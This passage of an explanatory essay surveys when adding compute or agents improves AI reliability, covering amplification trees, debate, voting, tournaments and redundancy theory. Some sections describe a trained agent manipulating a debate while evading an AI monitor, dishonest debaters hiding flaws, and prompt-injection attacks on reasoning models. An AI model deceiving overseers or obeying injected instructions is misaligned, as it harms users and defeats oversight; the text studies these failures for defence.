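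μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum covers every query Qᵢ that leads to it. For example, someone might ask when an event happened in order to work out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If N is 16 and 1,024 equally likely queries lead to the same sub-query, it is at least 5 bits simpler than any of them. If only eight queries lead to it, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is simpler at all. Splitting therefore protects workers when a sub-query reveals little about the question it came from, which also makes the work harder to do well.

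Christiano thought people could test whether simple queries are safe. Ten people each trying a query every 30 seconds could test about two million a year, and some deliberate searching might help them find attacks 10 to 1,000 times faster than by chance, so they could check with reasonable effort that 100 million random queries contain no attack. Christiano felt fairly safe relying on that many queries (about 27 bits of complexity) and unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

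The group also loses some abilities. Wei Dai gave the example of translating French, which often relies on a feel for the language that people can't break into steps. If no translator is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and if the work is split enough, the workers may be able to do little more than look words up in a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept such losses if a large enough group could still solve arbitrarily hard problems by other means, but he didn't know whether it could.

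Christiano was also sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one, and he hoped somebody would find a better one. He warned that a group can misbehave even if each member behaves well. For example, one worker might describe what the user wants, and another might work out which actions best satisfy that description. Each task is harmless on its own, but together they could produce a system that pursues its own picture of the user's wishes instead of cooperating with the user. Some ideas also spread through a group more easily than others, and those that spread best might be harmful. Christiano thought that applying the same methods to whole groups could probably solve this last problem.

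### Which messages reach the top?

Wentworth expanded on the worry about spreading ideas in the comments on his 2022 post. He imagined a worker far down a large tree who ignores the assigned sub-question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the worker above finds the argument compelling, they pass it up. A very large tree produces many such messages, and a worker who receives two of them has to choose which to pass on. Any message that reaches the top has therefore been selected many times for being compelling, whether or not it is true. This can happen even if everyone means well. Wentworth added that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which helps those answers spread.

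The process resembles best-of-N with a flawed reward model, where a longer search eventually finds answers that score well but aren't good. A simple model shows when extra levels make the problem worse. In this model, each worker reads replies from two others, and one in a thousand replies at the bottom level contains a misleading message. The table shows the chance that such a message reaches the final answer.

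| Chance that a worker passes the message on | 10 levels | 20 levels | 30 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 17% |
| 100% | 64% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With two replies per worker, misleading messages die out if workers pass them on less than half the time and spread if they do so more often. With ten replies per worker, the threshold would be one in ten, so workers in a wider tree have to be more careful.

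The model assumes that each worker decides independently. But copies of one worker are more likely to all believe a message or all reject it, so a message believed at one level will probably be believed at the rest. A large tree of copies could then act as a search for whatever that worker is vulnerable to. Christiano's limit on complexity might prevent this, but only if it also applies to the replies that workers read.

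Wei Dai asked for a more detailed account of how this would happen and thought Wentworth was too confident, though Dai too was sceptical of such trees. Another participant suggested using 90% or 99% of the labour to supervise the rest. Wentworth replied that designing such supervision looked about as hard as the original problem of making AI systems safe. Rohin Shah accepted that selection for compelling messages could become a major problem, but saw no good real-world evidence that it would be bad enough to make teams useless.

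One participant suggested that the tree is vulnerable mainly because it rarely tests its ideas against the world. People in a laboratory could consult the tree and run experiments on many of the sub-questions, which would expose some compelling but false claims before they spread. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. He also expected copies of himself to watch out for such claims, but he wasn't confident they would succeed, and he was more pessimistic about most other people.

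### Teams with a misleading member

The participants argued mostly from intuition, but Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) have since tested how one bad agent affects a small team of AI agents. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, they made one agent introduce subtle errors into its work. They used six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two for each of three ways of organizing the agents.

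| Arrangement | How agents communicate | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All talk to one another | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | One directs or judges others, who can also talk | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same work and can notice when one is wrong. The type of task may also explain some of the difference, because performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, and one of the linear systems and one of the flat ones did only programming. Huang and colleagues also tried telling agents to challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct their messages. Combining these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems.

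In a large tree, misleading messages may more often come from agents who are honestly mistaken. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three agents in a debate a false passage relevant to the question. They compared the debate with a vote among three agents who had received the same passages but couldn't talk to each other. When one agent had the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On questions of moral judgement, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models tested, because the misled agent sometimes convinced the others instead of being outvoted. When two or three agents had the passage, debate usually did better than the vote, by up to 24 points. But when all three had it, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent who hadn't seen it.

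Uninformed agents were no more likely to switch when they disagreed with a misled agent than when they disagreed with each other. Misled agents had more influence because they disagreed more often, and because of when they spoke. Other agents adopted the false answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misled agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. This is evidence against Wentworth's mechanism in small groups, but his argument requires messages selected from a large number of competitors, and these messages weren't.

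Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, tested much more heavily optimised messages. They trained one member of a four-agent debate to lead the other three to a wrong answer. Only the three honest agents' votes counted, so the trained agent could affect the result only by persuading them. On questions from MMLU-Pro, the attack reduced accuracy from 69% to 25%, while the strongest earlier method reduced it to 43%. An AI monitor flagged the trained agent in only 13% of debates, compared with 59% for the earlier method. The attack also worked on larger groups and on other models.

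Ordinary false claims therefore spread no better than other claims, but claims optimised to persuade spread very well. Wentworth's argument depends on whether selection in a large tree would optimise messages nearly as strongly as deliberate training does, which neither experiment measured.

Defences can work, but their timing matters. Becker and colleagues warned agents in one sentence that the extra information might be unreliable. This raised accuracy by up to 18 points in debates that ended in a vote, and did no measurable harm when the information was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never helped, perhaps because the other agents had already stated their answers. Ju and colleagues used examples of the attack to train honest agents to give the same answers they would have given without it. This largely removed the effect of both the researchers' own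 attack and the earlier one.

A test result may also have no effect if it arrives after the discussion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from different companies judged whether 600 short programs were correct. One round of debate removed nearly all the useful disagreement. After that, replacing one model's vote with the result of running the program never changed the majority in 2,037 attempts. Experiments like those suggested to Wentworth would therefore help more if workers saw the results before hearing one another's opinions, or if a clear result could overrule the vote.

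Agreement after a debate doesn't always mean that the agents were persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked at the internal activity of models that gave in to a majority and found that some still represented the premise behind their original answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work showing that agents give in much less often when even one other agent defends the correct answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

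Persuasive agents can be useful if they argue on both sides. In one kind of debate studied in AI safety, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person or another model decides which is right. According to *Debate to Deceive* (2026), Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that stronger and more persuasive debaters can lead to more truthful answers, possibly because a true answer is easier to defend and so skill helps the honest side more. In Wentworth's tree, by contrast, a compelling message may move up without anyone arguing against it.

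Debate can work on a large question only if the honest side can point to the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. A debater supports a claim with several smaller claims, and the debate continues on one of them. This repeats until the dispute is small enough to judge. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument if the honest debater knows which part is wrong.

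Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can find. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose a debater falsely argues that it has no factors below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can split whichever claim the opponent examines in the same way. After enough splits there may be a million ranges of numbers, nearly all of which contain no factor, so a judge who checks one will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

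Barnes and Christiano could construct similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no reliable way to tell them from honest ones, though a judge might learn to recognise this particular trick. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Two honest examples had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. If a complete argument had 60 claims and the judge were independently 99% sure of each one, the judge would be only about 55% sure of the whole argument. A dishonest debater could then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater would have no quick way to show otherwise.

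Earlier theorems about debate assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believed the same limit might apply to amplification, which also relies on splitting questions. A budget large enough to check every step would solve the problem but would leave little reason to hold the debate.

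### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer that doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a person judges the last one. The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and loses points for getting it wrong.

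Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each one a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself. An honest prover that knows all the answers could pick a true sub-claim and gain 0.1 points every time.

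The method needs arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. The claim would be false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a claim needs all q of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is q.

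For a debate with d levels, an honest prover who knows the answers and has a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. A prover who gives the right answer with probability a can expect at most

a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

against a good enough estimator. The estimator can make η smaller by using more compute, but the cost can rise quickly. In the theorem's bound, halving η takes four times as much compute, and adding one sub-claim per level takes about eight times as much. For the guarantee to mean anything, η also has to be small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If ρ is 4, each extra level therefore multiplies the bound by at least 16. The method saves work compared with checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims, so it offers little help with arguments in which every part has to be right.

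Without a stable argument from the prover, the estimator can still defeat a false claim, but the process may also reject a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need stability for usefulness, not for safety. They also assume that an honest prover can answer every sub-claim it raises and that the human judgement at the end is correct. A bias shared by all the judges, or a misleading sub-claim that fools them all, would therefore undermine the result. The paper's first version contained an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability. Barnes was impressed by the theory but didn't think it solved the examples she and Christiano had described, because those examples also require a way to accept long honest arguments, not just reject dishonest ones.

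Even a debater that follows the rules and argues truthfully can reveal information that it shouldn't, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

### Longer reasoning under attack

A single model also has to deal with misleading input, such as instructions hidden for it on a web page. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist such input. Neither model had been specially trained against the attacks. In one task, the researchers inserted text meant to make the model answer "42" to an arithmetic problem. In many of the tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

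There were important exceptions. When the rules were ambiguous, attackers could often find a wording that the rules didn't clearly forbid, and more reasoning didn't reliably prevent this. Some attacks also succeeded more often as reasoning first increased, because with very little reasoning the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less.

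Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its rules at five levels of compute, without telling them which level they were facing. For each level, the middle column shows how often attacks that had worked at other levels also worked there.

| Compute level | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
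| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but they still succeeded. The levels in between were about equally hard to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that already resist attacks fairly well, so combining longer reasoning with training against attacks may work best.

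In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues confirmed the benefit for smaller open models and then showed how it can reverse. They used budget forcing to vary the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Judged by its final answers, the model QwQ-32B ignored inserted instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. Its success at keeping secrets also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

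Wu and colleagues then checked the reasoning instead of the final answer, and counted a failure if forbidden content appeared anywhere in it. By this measure, one DeepSeek R1 model's resistance to inserted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its budget grew, probably because every extra token is another chance to write something forbidden. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 per token, the model would fail about 1% of the time with 100 tokens and 80% of the time with 16,000.

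These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because a model can consider an inserted instruction in its reasoning and then reject it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this usually does little harm if the attacker cares only about the final answer. It matters much more if the model is keeping a secret and the attacker can read its reasoning. Developers can hide the reasoning, but in one public competition people extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

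Hiding the reasoning also doesn't help if a model can act before it has finished thinking. Wu and colleagues simulated tool use during reasoning and measured how often inserted instructions led to an unsafe action. One Phi-4 model resisted every time with a budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. Because the tool use was simulated, models trained to use tools may behave differently. But if an agent has already sent an email, rejecting the instruction later in its reasoning won't undo the harm.

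## Under what conditions is improvement guaranteed?

*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) shows when repetition can produce dependable results from parts that fail at random. The parts were relays and idealised nerve cells, but the same calculation applies to workers who answer yes or no, and to whoever combines their answers.

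### When the vote counter makes mistakes

Von Neumann's basic part takes three yes-or-no inputs and outputs the more common one. With probability ε the part fails and outputs the opposite. Suppose all three inputs should be the same, and each is wrong independently with probability η. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

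If each input is wrong 10% of the time, a voting part that never fails would reduce the error to 2.8%. A voting part that fails 5% of the time reduces it only to 7.5%. One that fails 20% of the time raises it to 21.7%, so it would be better to use a single input without a vote.

Engineers can add more layers, in which each part takes a vote among three separately produced outputs from the previous layer. The table starts with inputs that are wrong 10% of the time.

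| How often each part fails | Error after 1 layer | After 3 layers | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| 15% | 17.0% | 22.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 21.7% | 30.9% | 50% |

When ε is below 1/6, the error settles at

½ [1 − √((1 − 6ε) / (1 − 2ε))],

which is slightly more than ε if ε is small. When ε is 1/6 or more, the error climbs towards 50%, and the output then carries no information. Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. Parts that fail 15% of the time settle at 31.1%, which is much worse than the original inputs.

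The error can never fall below ε, because the last part fails that often however good its inputs are. If a language model misreports the majority answer 5% of the time, giving it a million answers instead of a thousand won't bring the error below 5%. A program that counts identical answers hardly ever fails, which is one reason voting is a convenient way to combine results. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each message on a large bundle of lines instead of reducing the result to a single output. He counted the message as a yes if nearly all the lines carried a yes. With sufficiently reliable parts and enough lines, he could make the error as small as he liked, although whatever reads the bundle can still make a mistake.

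Independence matters as much as the failure rate. If the three inputs are always wrong together, the vote corrects nothing, and a voting part that fails 5% of the time raises a 10% error rate to 14%.

Most steps in a computation combine different facts rather than vote on copies of one fact. All of those facts may have to be right, so the error can reach ε + 3η. Von Neumann therefore alternated steps that compute with steps that vote. His proof for this arrangement requires parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and keeping the final error to 2% requires a failure rate of at most 0.41%. He called the procedure impractical. Each extra level of depth roughly triples the number of parts, so a computation ten levels deep needs about 59,000.

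He also noted that the 0.73% came from his construction, while the limit of 1/6 was essential. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for three-input parts of any kind, if each output feeds only one other part. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to parts with any odd number of inputs. The limit is 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven, so an aggregator that reads more answers can tolerate a higher failure rate of its own. When Yang (2024) reviewed the subject in *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*, the exact limit was still unknown for circuits that use one result in several places.

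If the final vote count is reliable, Condorcet's jury theorem also applies to repeated runs of a whole circuit. Yang shows that if a circuit is wrong with probability ½ − δ, a majority vote over m independent runs is wrong with probability at most exp(−2δ²m). For a circuit that is wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote over 250 runs is wrong less than 1% of the time.

### Reliability amplification

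Christiano ran into a similar problem in 2016 with his plan to build capable groups out of weaker workers. Suppose each worker has a 1% chance of turning against the user, whatever question it receives, and a group of ten turns against the user if any member does. The group then has an almost 10% chance of doing so, and a group of ten such groups has a 63% chance. Each level makes the system more capable but also more likely to fail. Reliability amplification is meant to make these random failures rarer.

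In Christiano's scheme, three workers discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then say which proposals they approve of, and the process picks at random among those with the most approvals. Let ε be the chance that a worker is bad. Exactly one of the three is bad with probability about 3ε, and two or more are bad with probability only about 3ε², so the main danger is a single bad worker.

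How much the vote helps depends on how well the two good workers can spot the bad proposal. If ε is 1% and they can't tell the proposals apart, the bad one wins a third of the time and the failure rate stays at about 1%. If the bad one wins one time in ten, the rate falls to about 0.3%, and if it never wins, the rate falls to 0.03%. The vote cuts the failure rate from ε to the order of ε² only in the last case. Otherwise it divides the rate by a roughly constant factor.

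Alternating grouping and voting improves reliability only if voting removes more failures than grouping adds. A group of ten multiplies a small failure rate ε by about 10, and an ideal three-way vote among such groups then gives a failure rate of about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². This is lower than ε only if ε starts below about 1 in 300. A full cycle lowers a failure rate of 0.1% to 0.03%, but raises a rate of 1% to 2.6%.

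If voting only divides failures by a constant factor, the cost in ability matters too. Let grouping add Δ′ to ability and multiply failures by R′, and let voting subtract Δ from ability and divide failures by R. Christiano's condition for gaining both ability and reliability is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, suppose grouping adds five points of ability and multiplies failures by 10, while each round of voting subtracts one point and divides failures by 3. Slightly more than two rounds of voting cancel out the increase in failures, leaving a gain of almost three points. Christiano found it plausible that real procedures would meet the condition, but he was not sure.

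Engineers who run a computation three times can rely on every working copy to produce the same right answer. But Christiano's workers may have many acceptable answers and no way to settle on one. He imagines a worker that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good copies can't agree, voting can't identify the bad answer or reduce the failure rate below 1%.

Agreement is harder still when plans take several steps. Three good workers may each propose a sensible first move from a different plan. Once the group picks one of these moves, it depends on the worker whose plan it came from, and if that worker later fails, the others can't carry on. The workers therefore need to agree on a shared plan as well as the next action.

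The copies of an ordinary computation also can't outwit one another. In a group of two people and a hostile superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably get its way despite having only one vote. Even if the people never accepted its proposal, it could cast the deciding vote between their two proposals and choose one with a flaw too subtle for them to see. The scheme therefore needs workers of roughly equal ability.

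Finally, running a computation three times takes three times as much compute but doesn't make any single run worse. But workers who have to argue about one another's proposals have less time to think about their own, and Christiano did not know whether the process could make up for that. He concluded that the problem can't be solved without extra assumptions of this kind.

### Tournaments

A tournament doesn't need the workers to agree on an answer in advance. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved when one can bring the chance of a right answer as close to 100% as anyone wants. (This Chen is not the first author of the work on voting and question difficulty.)

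In their knockout version, a model writes N candidate solutions and a program pairs them at random. The model compares each pair K times, the solution it prefers more often goes through to the next round, and the last one left is the answer. The whole process takes at most (K + 1)N calls. The proof makes two assumptions about the question:

- The model has some chance p of writing a correct solution, however small.
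- When it compares any correct solution with any incorrect one, it prefers the correct one with probability c, which is more than one half.

The tournament then fails with probability at most

(1 − p)ᴺ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ exp(−2K(c − ½)²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct, and the second covers the chance that a correct candidate loses a match. Both shrink exponentially as N and K grow together. If p is 10% and c is 70%, the formula guarantees 99% accuracy with 53 candidates and 89 comparisons per match, or about 4,700 calls in total.

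Raising N alone also works, but more slowly. If a share x of the solutions in one round is correct and the model makes one comparison per match, the share in the next round is

x + (2c − 1)x(1 − x).

This is larger than x whenever c is above one half, so doubling the number of candidates never lowers the chance of a right answer. On questions that meet both assumptions, the knockout therefore achieves dominance. The table applies the formula to a model that writes a correct solution 10% of the time. In the third column, a solution wins a match if it is preferred in at least two of three comparisons.

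| Candidates | c = 70%, one comparison | c = 70%, three comparisons | c = 40%, one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 24% | 32% | 5% |
| 64 | 50% | 72% | 3% |
| 1,024 | 85% | 98% | 1% |

Unlike a vote, a tournament can select the correct answer even when that answer is uncommon, as long as it wins its comparisons. But if the model tends to pick wrong solutions over correct ones, as in the last column, a bigger tournament gives worse results, much as a bigger vote does when the most common answer is wrong.

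The second assumption has to hold for every pair, and one persuasive wrong answer can break it. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are correct, 10% contain a persuasive mistake, and the other 70% are plainly wrong. The model picks correct solutions over plainly wrong ones 90% of the time, but over persuasive ones only 40% of the time, and it can't tell the two wrong kinds apart. With one comparison per match, a knockout among 64 candidates returns a correct solution 80% of the time. The figure falls to 68% with 1,024 candidates and to 22% with about a million. The early rounds remove the plainly wrong solutions, and in later rounds the persuasive ones gradually displace the correct ones.

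The league version avoids this particular failure. Each candidate meets K randomly chosen opponents, and the one with the highest win rate becomes the answer. In the example, a correct solution wins 77% of its matches on average and a persuasive one 52%, so a large enough league would almost always choose correctly. Chen and colleagues prove this for any question on which some correct solutions have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one. If the gap is Δ and the model writes such a solution with probability q, the league fails with probability at most

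(1 − q)ᴺ + 2N exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2N exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8).

The league can also fail where the knockout works. A wrong solution might narrowly lose to correct ones but beat other wrong ones nearly every time. If most candidates are wrong, this solution will have the best record in the league, but a large knockout would eventually remove it.

On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose from 45% to 55% as a knockout using both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 grew to 64 candidates. On the Diamond subset, the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. The two-model knockout with eight candidates takes about 36 calls, including comparisons, and was more accurate than a vote over 64 answers. The league's results were similar to the knockout's, and comparing each of 16 candidates with four or five opponents worked about as well as comparing it with all 15.

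Accuracy of 55% is far below the 100% that the theorem guarantees, which suggests that many questions didn't meet its assumptions. Chen and colleagues checked this by selecting questions on which the models had written both correct and incorrect solutions and had mostly preferred the correct ones. In new runs on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off, and stricter selection brought it closer to 100%. The selection relied on estimates from a limited number of comparisons, so some of the remaining questions probably still didn't meet the assumption that every correct solution beats every incorrect one.

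The assumption seems most likely to hold when a model can compare two lines of reasoning and see where one goes wrong. On engineering questions, larger tournaments helped Llama, Qwen and the mixture of both. On philosophy questions, which depend more on knowledge, Llama gained more than the other two. If a model doesn't know a fact, seeing two answers that disagree about it may not help.

### Networks of checks

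Tournaments compare complete solutions. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) instead uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes to study teams that check the parts of one solution. These codes add checks on small, overlapping groups of a message's bits, so that a receiver can work out missing bits from the ones that arrived.

In the agent version, the message is a list of claims that may be true or false, such as the steps of a proof. Some agents judge single claims, and others check whether a small group of claims is right as a whole. An agent may give no verdict, a check may time out, or a message may get lost, and each of these failures leaves a blank. The theory assumes that every verdict that arrives is correct.

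Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik illustrate this with a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 wrongly turns 2k + 2j into 2(k + j + 1). Agents confirm steps 1 and 2 but give no verdict on steps 3 and 4. A check on steps 1 and 4 together passes, so step 4 must be right. A check on steps 1, 2 and 3 together fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are right, the mistake must be in step 3. The team has found the mistake even though the agent responsible for that step gave no verdict.

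Now suppose the agent for step 2 gives no verdict either. The failed check shows that step 2 or step 3 is wrong, but not which one, and the only other check on these steps has timed out. A budget for more rounds of messages would not help, because the agents would learn nothing new. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that whatever remains unresolved at the end is always a cluster of this kind, in which no working check can settle any claim using what the team knows about the claims outside the cluster. Adding a check can resolve the cluster. Here, a check on steps 1 and 2 would pass, which would confirm step 2 and show that step 3 is wrong.

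A passing check is more informative than a failing one because it confirms every claim it covers. After a failure, the team can identify the wrong claim only if it already knows that all the others are right.

More rounds can never make the result worse in this model. A message can fill in a blank but can't replace a right verdict with a wrong one, so the number of unresolved claims can't rise. For very large networks with few short loops, the theory also predicts what share of claims will stay unresolved. The simplest case uses parity checks, which show whether the number of true claims in a group is odd or even. Suppose every check works, each covers six claims, and each claim belongs to three checks. If agents give no verdict on 40% of the claims, the network can eventually resolve practically all of them. At 45%, about 32% of all claims remain unresolved however many rounds the agents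 run. With ordinary tests, which are not parity checks, some claims generally remain unresolved even if every test works.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also use the free-disposal argument to prove that a larger budget can't worsen the best available design. This helps a designer who can find that design, but it doesn't mean that adding agents to an existing team is safe.

The theory's best guarantees depend on leaving out confidently wrong messages and failures that several agents share. Suppose a check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, the agent for step 3 wrongly calls that step valid, and the agent for step 2 gives no verdict. The failed check then seems to prove that step 2 contains the mistake. The team rejects a sound step because of one false verdict, and other checks may use that conclusion. The theory therefore suits systems built around a proof checker much better than it suits agents that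 trade opinions.

### What each guarantee assumes

The table compares the main assumptions, including the one behind MAKER's votes on single steps.

| Assumption | Where a proof relies on it | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| On every step, the right answer is likelier than any wrong one | Voting on each step | More votes make failure on a hard step more certain |
| Errors are independent | Voting, von Neumann's circuits, reliability amplification, networks of checks | Copies repeat a mistake and outvote the right answer |
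| Comparisons favour correct solutions | Knockouts, for every pair; leagues, on average | A persuasive wrong answer wins more often as candidates are added |
| Every verdict is correct or blank | Networks of checks | One false verdict produces others |
| The aggregator fails less often than its threshold | Von Neumann's circuits | Each new layer brings the error closer to 50% |

Some of these conditions are much easier to test than others. Developers can measure an aggregator's failure rate by giving it sets of answers whose correct combination they already know. They can estimate how independent workers' errors are by giving several workers the same questions. The results described earlier suggest that errors from copies of one model are often far from independent.

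Assumptions about every step or every pair are harder to confirm, because a single exception can break the guarantee. Suppose developers test 1,000 randomly chosen steps of a million-step task and find no hard ones. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 0.3% of the steps, or 3,000, could still be hard. All such tests also need questions with known answers.

### Keeping the old answer as a fallback

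A process could try to avoid all these assumptions by keeping the answer from the smaller budget unless the new one is better, but it then needs a way to tell which is better. Suppose the two answers are right or wrong independently, and that when exactly one is right, a comparison picks it 70% of the time.

| | Small budget alone | Large budget alone | Comparison picks between them |
|---|---|---|---|
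| Question A | 90% | 60% | 83% |
| Question B | 40% | 80% | 71% |

The fallback limits the damage on question A but doesn't prevent it, and on question B it gives up some of what the larger budget gained. Let u be the chance that only the new answer is right, and v the chance that only the old one is. Choosing between them does at least as well as keeping the old answer if the comparison is right with probability at least

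v / (u + v).

This is 14% for question B but 86% for question A. If the old answer is always right and the new one sometimes isn't, the comparison has to be perfect.

This also explains why comparisons in a knockout need to be only slightly better than chance. The candidates all come from the same source, so u and v are equal and the threshold is one half. For answers from a small and a large budget, u and v need not be equal, and the process usually has no information about which answer is more likely to be right on a given question.

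The two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. If the comparison replaces a wrong answer with a right one with probability s, and keeps a right answer over a wrong one with probability k, accuracy changes by

su − (1 − k)v.

A low s wastes some of the new budget but never reduces accuracy below its old level. Guaranteeing dominance on every question requires k to be 1, so a cautious process should require strong evidence before replacing an old answer. Even AgentAuditor, which raised average accuracy, sometimes replaced a correct majority answer.

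Small losses also add up if the process repeats the comparison each time its budget grows. Suppose its first answer is right, the next 100 are wrong, and each comparison independently keeps the right one 99% of the time. The process keeps the first answer through all 100 comparisons only 37% of the time. If it instead changes its answer only when a sound proof checker accepts a proof of the new one, it always keeps the first answer.
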